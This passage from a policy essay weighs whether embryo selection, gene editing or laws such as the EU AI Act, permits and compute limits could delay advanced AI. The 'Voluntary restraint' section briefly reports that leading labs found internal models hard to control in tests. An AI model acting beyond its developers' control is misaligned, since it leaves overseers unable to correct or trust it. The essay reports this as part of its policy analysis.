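| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, with all common variants known | 9 points |
| Nucleus's model of 2026 | 7.2 points |
| *How to Make Superbabies* | about 6 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, with the best score of 2016 | about 3 points |

Nobody has confirmed any of these gains in adults. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* reports that the first baby selected on several such scores was born in mid-2020, so that child is now six. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, a finding Nucleus is appealing. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine holds that such screening is not ready for clinical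 use, even against disease. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided.

Research on disease also gives reason for caution. *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021) discusses a theoretical model that predicts few benefits from selecting against conditions that depend on many genes. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared selection by breast-cancer score with ordinary grading of embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would change a child's health. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* confirms that fertility clinics do not offer the method as standard care.

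### Repeated selection and gene editing

Much larger gains would require selecting more than once. In iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman described in 2009, a laboratory would:

1. read the DNA of many embryos and keep the best;
2. turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm;
3. combine these to make new embryos;
4. repeat the cycle until the gains are large enough.

Shulman and Bostrom allow up to six months for growing the eggs and sperm in each round, so a dozen rounds would take about six years. The same number of ordinary generations would take some 330 years, based on the average age of Icelandic mothers. The result could be several standard deviations beyond the starting population.

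The main obstacle to iterated embryo selection is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. The embryos would descend from many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests the method may not be feasible for decades and cites human cloning, which people long expected but which, as far as anyone knows, has never happened. Nobody knows how moving so far outside the existing range of genetic scores would affect a person's health or mind, since the scores are based on people within that range.

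Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. It could add variants that neither parent has, but each edit would contribute very little to a trait like intelligence and would risk damaging other parts of the genome. Polygenic scores are also a poor guide to which edits to make, because a marker may predict intelligence only because it lies near the variant that affects it, and changing that marker would do nothing. Writing whole chromosomes from scratch would avoid editing one place at a time, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the cost of a full genome at about a billion dollars. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, considers the effects of embryo editing on the species unclear.

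### Why enhancement takes a generation

A person selected as an embryo in 2027 will be about 22 in 2050, roughly old enough to begin a research career, regardless of how many IQ points selection added. Exceptional students might start a few years earlier, but most would need a few more years of training. The table applies the same delay to methods that don't exist yet, using invented dates for when they become available.

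| Method | Assumed birth | Aged 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among about ten embryos | 2028 | 2050 |
| Selection among hundreds, if laboratories can make eggs by 2035 | 2036 | 2058 |
| A dozen rounds of repeated selection, starting in 2040 | 2047 | 2069 |

The early numbers would also be small. Suppose parents use selection for 10,000 births a year, each child gains 7.2 IQ points, and the parents are otherwise average. About 59 of these children would have an IQ above 145, instead of 14. An additional 45 such people a year could hardly change the pace of world research.

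Forecasts put the arrival of AI that can do most research at about 2047 at the latest, before the first children selected in 2027 finish university. If the forecasts are roughly right, deliberate genetic change can't affect who builds such AI, however quickly biologists improve the methods.

Methods that work on adults would avoid the delay, but none seems likely to produce a large gain soon. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his view that nutrition and similar measures offer modest improvements. He thinks brain-computer implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the health risks. Existing implants help some paralysed people control a computer, which is very different from making healthy people think better. Doctors use gene editing to treat adults with certain blood diseases, but editing for intelligence would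 have to reach a large share of the brain's cells, and it couldn't redo the development that genes guided in childhood.

### Whether AI should wait

Some people concerned about AI safety draw the opposite conclusion from the delay, arguing that AI development should be delayed until human biology can keep up. In recent years, Yudkowsky has argued for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. He thinks present researchers don't know how to make a superhuman machine safe, and that one possible solution is to produce much more intelligent humans, who might work it out.

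The institute he co-founded was once less sure that enhancement would help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) wrote that repeated embryo selection might be one of very few technologies able to change the odds that safe AI comes first, but it could not tell whether selection would raise or lower them. A smarter humanity might be wiser and more careful. But many people can work on powerful AI in parallel, while safety may depend on a few lines of thought that are hard to divide. In that case, more brilliant researchers would speed up work on powerful AI more than work on safety.

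The delay also makes a short pause useless for this purpose. If a pause lasted ten years, children selected as embryos in 2027 would still be in primary school when it ended. It would have to last about 25 years for the embryo selection now on sale to make any difference, and more than 40 for repeated selection to do so on the schedule assumed above.

Opponents reply that nobody could sustain a pause for so long. Besiroglu's point that restrictions get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper applies here too. A pause would slow the research that lowers the cost, but even if the cost fell by only 30% a year, today's $1 billion training run would cost about $130,000 after 25 years.

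This is a strong objection to a plan that depends on enhancement, but a weaker one to a pause in general, because even five more years would give ordinary researchers time to study how to make AI safe.

### Genetic engineering as a fallback

Alexander expects genetic engineering to bring about a singularity if AI doesn't, and he thinks a civilization that can't produce "superbabies with arbitrary IQs" by 2100 will have failed badly. If the first people produced by repeated selection turned 22 in 2069, they would have 31 years to transform the world before 2100. They might also build the AI that their predecessors had failed to build, which would bring about the Singularity in the sense that requires machine intelligence.

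An intelligence explosion among people would be slow. Machines that improve their own design could test the result within days or months, while biologists who improved a method of selection would have to wait about twenty years to learn how intelligent and healthy the children had become. There would be time for only one such test between 2069 and 2100, so large changes by 2100 would have to come from the first attempt.

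Alexander's probabilities require genetic engineering to have a high chance of success. If there is a 20% chance that AI does not bring about a singularity by 2100, genetic engineering would have to bring one about in 50 to 75% of those cases to leave only a 5 to 10% chance of neither. That seems too high for a method that depends on unproven steps. Both routes could also fail for the same reason, since a world with rules strict enough to stop AI for 70 years might well forbid engineering children too. Genetic engineering is a possible fallback for late in the century, but a much less dependable one than Alexander suggests.

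He is more convincing about the genetic decline itself, which parents could reverse with technology far short of a singularity. If 31% of children in a single generation came from embryos selected for a gain of 7.2 points, the average would rise by 2.2 points, which matches the highest estimate of the loss by 2100. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, fertility treatment is unlikely ever to account for more than about 10% of American births, so reaching 31% would probably require an easier way of obtaining eggs.

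## How fast laws move and whether they can delay AI

Law is the last slow process in the comparison, and the only one that people might use to slow AI down on purpose. People often claim that laws are too slow to keep up with technology, so AI will have changed the world before the rules are in place. This seems to conflict with another common claim, that regulation can hold a technology back for decades, as it arguably did with nuclear energy.

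The legal scholar Gary Marchant calls the slowness of law the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that technology is speeding up while the legal process is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often gridlocked, agencies rarely revise their rules, and court cases drag on. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under no real rules. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he adds that regulators traditionally look at whether a product is safe and works, while new technologies also raise questions about privacy and autonomy. AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* cites a US intelligence forecast that the time from developing a technology to retiring it is shrinking from decades to years.

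Both claims can be true, because some activities are legal until a law forbids them, while others need approval first. In most countries a company can train a large AI model without permission, so it can continue while lawmakers debate new rules. But it can't run driverless taxis in California or let software prescribe drugs in Utah without official approval. If changing the law takes five years, a company that wants to train models gets five years without new rules, while a company that needs a change in prescribing law has to wait five years.

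### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best example of how long a major new law takes. It is the first legal framework for AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | – |
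| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main points | 2 years 8 months |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses apply | 3 years 9 months |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | Rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI apply | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses apply | 6 years 7 months |
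| August 2028 | Rules for the remaining high-risk systems apply | 7 years 3 months |

When the Commission proposed the law, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3. The high-risk rules are still a year from taking effect, and OpenAI has since released three new generations by its own numbering, GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6. It has replaced its best model at least nine times, counting versions such as GPT-4o and o3.

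The proposal also went out of date while legislators were debating it. It sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no chapter on general-purpose models, because ChatGPT appeared only 19 months later. Negotiators added one before they agreed on the law. This is a clear case of the pacing problem, but it also shows that legislators can adapt an unfinished law to new technology.

The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Parliament approved the delay in June 2026, and the Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Companies got 16 more months, but their duties stayed the same (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December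 2027*, 2026). If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 16-fold in that time.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendment only gives Brussels more time. The amendment took seven months from proposal to final approval, while the Act itself took three years. Legislators can evidently move much faster when a deadline is close and the change is small. They can also pass a narrow prohibition within months, since the same amendment banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

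### Bills in Congress

The United States has been slower still. In March 2023, the AI policy expert Merve Hickok told a House committee that the country lacked the laws it needed to manage AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticizes Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, for then conducting much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors.

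By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and submit to outside audits. A Senate draft goes further and would create a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

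Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years. A federal law could therefore remove some restrictions on AI while adding others. A bill by Senator Ted Cruz would only remove restrictions. The law firm Hooper Lundy says it would let AI developers apply for waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

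Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 expire, and members must reintroduce them. According to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senator Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, wants to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies. In a letter to both men, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) complains that the Senate is acting too slowly and expects the party to hold at most 56 seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and all need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so Democrats can't pass a law alone.

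Public opinion might help AI laws pass. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But if Congress started in January 2027 and moved at the speed of the AI Act, the law would enter into force in April 2030. Many forecasters now expect very capable AI at least a year before that. Companies may adapt earlier if they see a law coming, and the governance expert Nuala O'Connor advises them in *Newsweek* to build up their internal controls now.

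### Permits that already exist

California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways without passing a new law. On 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into a closed construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless freeway trips on 11 November. The ban took six days because Waymo already needed a permit, and the department added a restriction to it.

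The department banned Waymo from California freeways in November even though Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Good average safety didn't outweigh a specific, recurring fault. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and reported more than a dozen similar incidents to federal regulators in June. The ban also led Waymo to suspend freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

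The department has given no date for lifting the ban. Waymo must first prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The ban therefore delays the use of the technology much more than its development.

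Utah shows how an authority can loosen an old rule step by step. Medical law generally reserves prescribing for licensed people, so an AI system needs an exception. In May 2024, Utah's legislature created an office to handle such exceptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can change how a rule applies to one product for a limited time, but only together with the agency responsible for that field. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the state made exceptions to its laws on licensing, professional conduct and telehealth, among others, for a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions.

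In September 2026, the company Nolla Health launched a pilot in the state in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. The AI prescribes on its own for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions every day.
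3. A physician checks a sample of its decisions once a week.

The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it can't treat severe acne. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Even so, the pilot will last a year and cover one condition in a state with about 1% of the country's population.

State approval may not be enough either. The law professor Sara Gerke notes in *ASCO AI in Oncology* that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and she asks whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Utah's medical board raised concerns about the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce promised in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) to involve the board more in vetting future pilots. If the number of states that let AI prescribe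 for a common condition doubled every two years from one in 2026, all fifty would allow it by about 2038. That rate is a guess, but it illustrates how a very capable technology could take more than a decade to spread through one regulated profession.

### Rules on using AI and rules on developing it

The Waymo and Utah rules govern what AI may do in the world. Such rules could delay transformative AI in the strict sense, which requires large economic effects. They can hardly delay the creation of AI that can do most research, because a laboratory doesn't need a driving permit or a medical licence to train a model.

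Rules on development could delay both. But most existing and proposed ones require companies to document, test or report on their models, which is a small cost for a company that spends billions on computing. The AI Act, for example, adds duties for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but it doesn't forbid training them.

A licence could cause a longer delay, depending on when companies need it. Suppose a company takes a year to develop each generation and a regulator takes six months to review it. If the company needs approval only for release, it can develop the next model during the review. The public then gets every model six months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the company needs approval before starting the next model, each generation takes 18 months instead of 12, and after four generations the company is two years behind.

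Hickenlooper suggests that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's study that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. If a ban removed all of that help, progress that now takes two years would take about 3.4 years. A ban on fully autonomous research would have less effect, because people could still use AI to write code and run experiments. The delay would be longer if AI's contribution soon grows quickly, as the forecasters expect.

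A limit on computing power could have the largest effect. Growth in computing power (4.5-fold a year) and better algorithms (threefold a year) together improve training by a factor of 13.5 a year. If governments froze the size of training runs, only the algorithms would improve, and progress would continue at

ln 3 / ln 13.5 ≈ 42%

of its former speed. AI that was two years away would then be almost five years away, and AI that was ten years away would be about 24 years away.

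These figures could be wrong in either direction. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a strict limit might also slow progress on algorithms. But AI might speed up that work, and companies could shift computing power from training models to running them. And because training a model of the same ability takes less and less computing power, as Besiroglu pointed out, governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

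A limit in one country would mostly let other countries catch up. *Newsweek* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is open to a verifiable pause if it is "truly global" and includes China, but he considers that unlikely. He would rather have democracies regulate the pace of their own companies and restrict exports of advanced chips so that China doesn't overtake them.

### China's draft export controls

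On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that developers have already made public, and the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable.

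The controls could make some Chinese systems harder to obtain elsewhere, but they don't limit what Chinese companies may develop, so they are unlikely to have much effect on when the most advanced AI arrives. They also show another way around slow lawmaking. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance. This gives Beijing some control from the start, while European companies have years to prepare for the AI Act.

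### Voluntary restraint

Companies can also slow down without a law. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

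Keeping a model internal doesn't necessarily delay the next one. Staff can use it for research, and the computing power that would have served customers can run experiments instead. Withholding models could therefore delay AI's effects on the economy while speeding up its development. If the leading company stopped training altogether, it would delay the most advanced AI only until a rival caught up. With a rival six months behind that kept going, the delay would be at most six months.

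A joint pause would last longer, but it could break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

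The antitrust suit may well fail, since publicly supporting a slowdown is different from agreeing to one with competitors. But it could make companies more cautious about coordinating a slowdown. American antitrust law dates from 1890 and applies to AI companies without amendment, so old laws can keep AI development going as well as hold it back.

### What changes in an emergency

Governments act much faster after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act, a long and complicated security law, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2019, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, and they allowed it to fly again 20 months later. As with Waymo, the regulators could act quickly because aircraft already needed their approval.

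Nobody needs such approval to train an AI model, which makes an emergency halt more difficult. Senator Bernie Sanders has declared a national emergency over AI and called for a pause, but a senator's declaration has no legal force. O'Connor thinks it is uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide federal pause. Congress could create such a mechanism within weeks if it agreed that the danger was immediate, but it would probably agree only after a visible disaster, when the systems that caused it had already been built.

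An emergency can also speed up technology. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, although vaccines usually take much longer. If a government saw AI mainly as a race with a rival state, it might waive permit requirements instead of tightening them.

### How long each measure could delay AI

The delays in the table are guesses, based on the cases and calculations above. They assume that governments enforce each measure reasonably well.

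| Measure | What it delays | Guess at the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for medicine, driving and similar work | Use in that field | 5 to 15 years |
| Rules like the EU's for high-risk uses | Use in the countries concerned | Up to 2 years |
| Approval before release | Public use | 6 to 12 months |
| A pause by one leading company | The most advanced AI | Up to 6 months |
| China's draft export controls | Use of some Chinese systems abroad | Less than a year |
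| A ban on AI doing AI research | Development | 1 to 2 years |
| An emergency halt in one country | Development there | 1 to 2 years |
| A worldwide limit on training | Development | 3 to 14 years |

How long a worldwide limit would delay AI depends mostly on how far away AI is when the limit begins. If AI that can do most research would otherwise arrive in 2028, freezing the size of training runs now would postpone it to about 2031. If it would otherwise arrive in 2036, the freeze would postpone it to about 2050, close to the time when children born in 2026 could start to affect research. A complete ban could delay AI longer, but only if every country capable of training such models kept to it for decades.

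Permit requirements are much more likely to last, because they already exist and an authority has to act to remove them. Even if very capable AI arrives in 2028, these requirements could keep it out of much medical work until the 2030s or early 2040s, when ageing countries will be short of doctors and carers.
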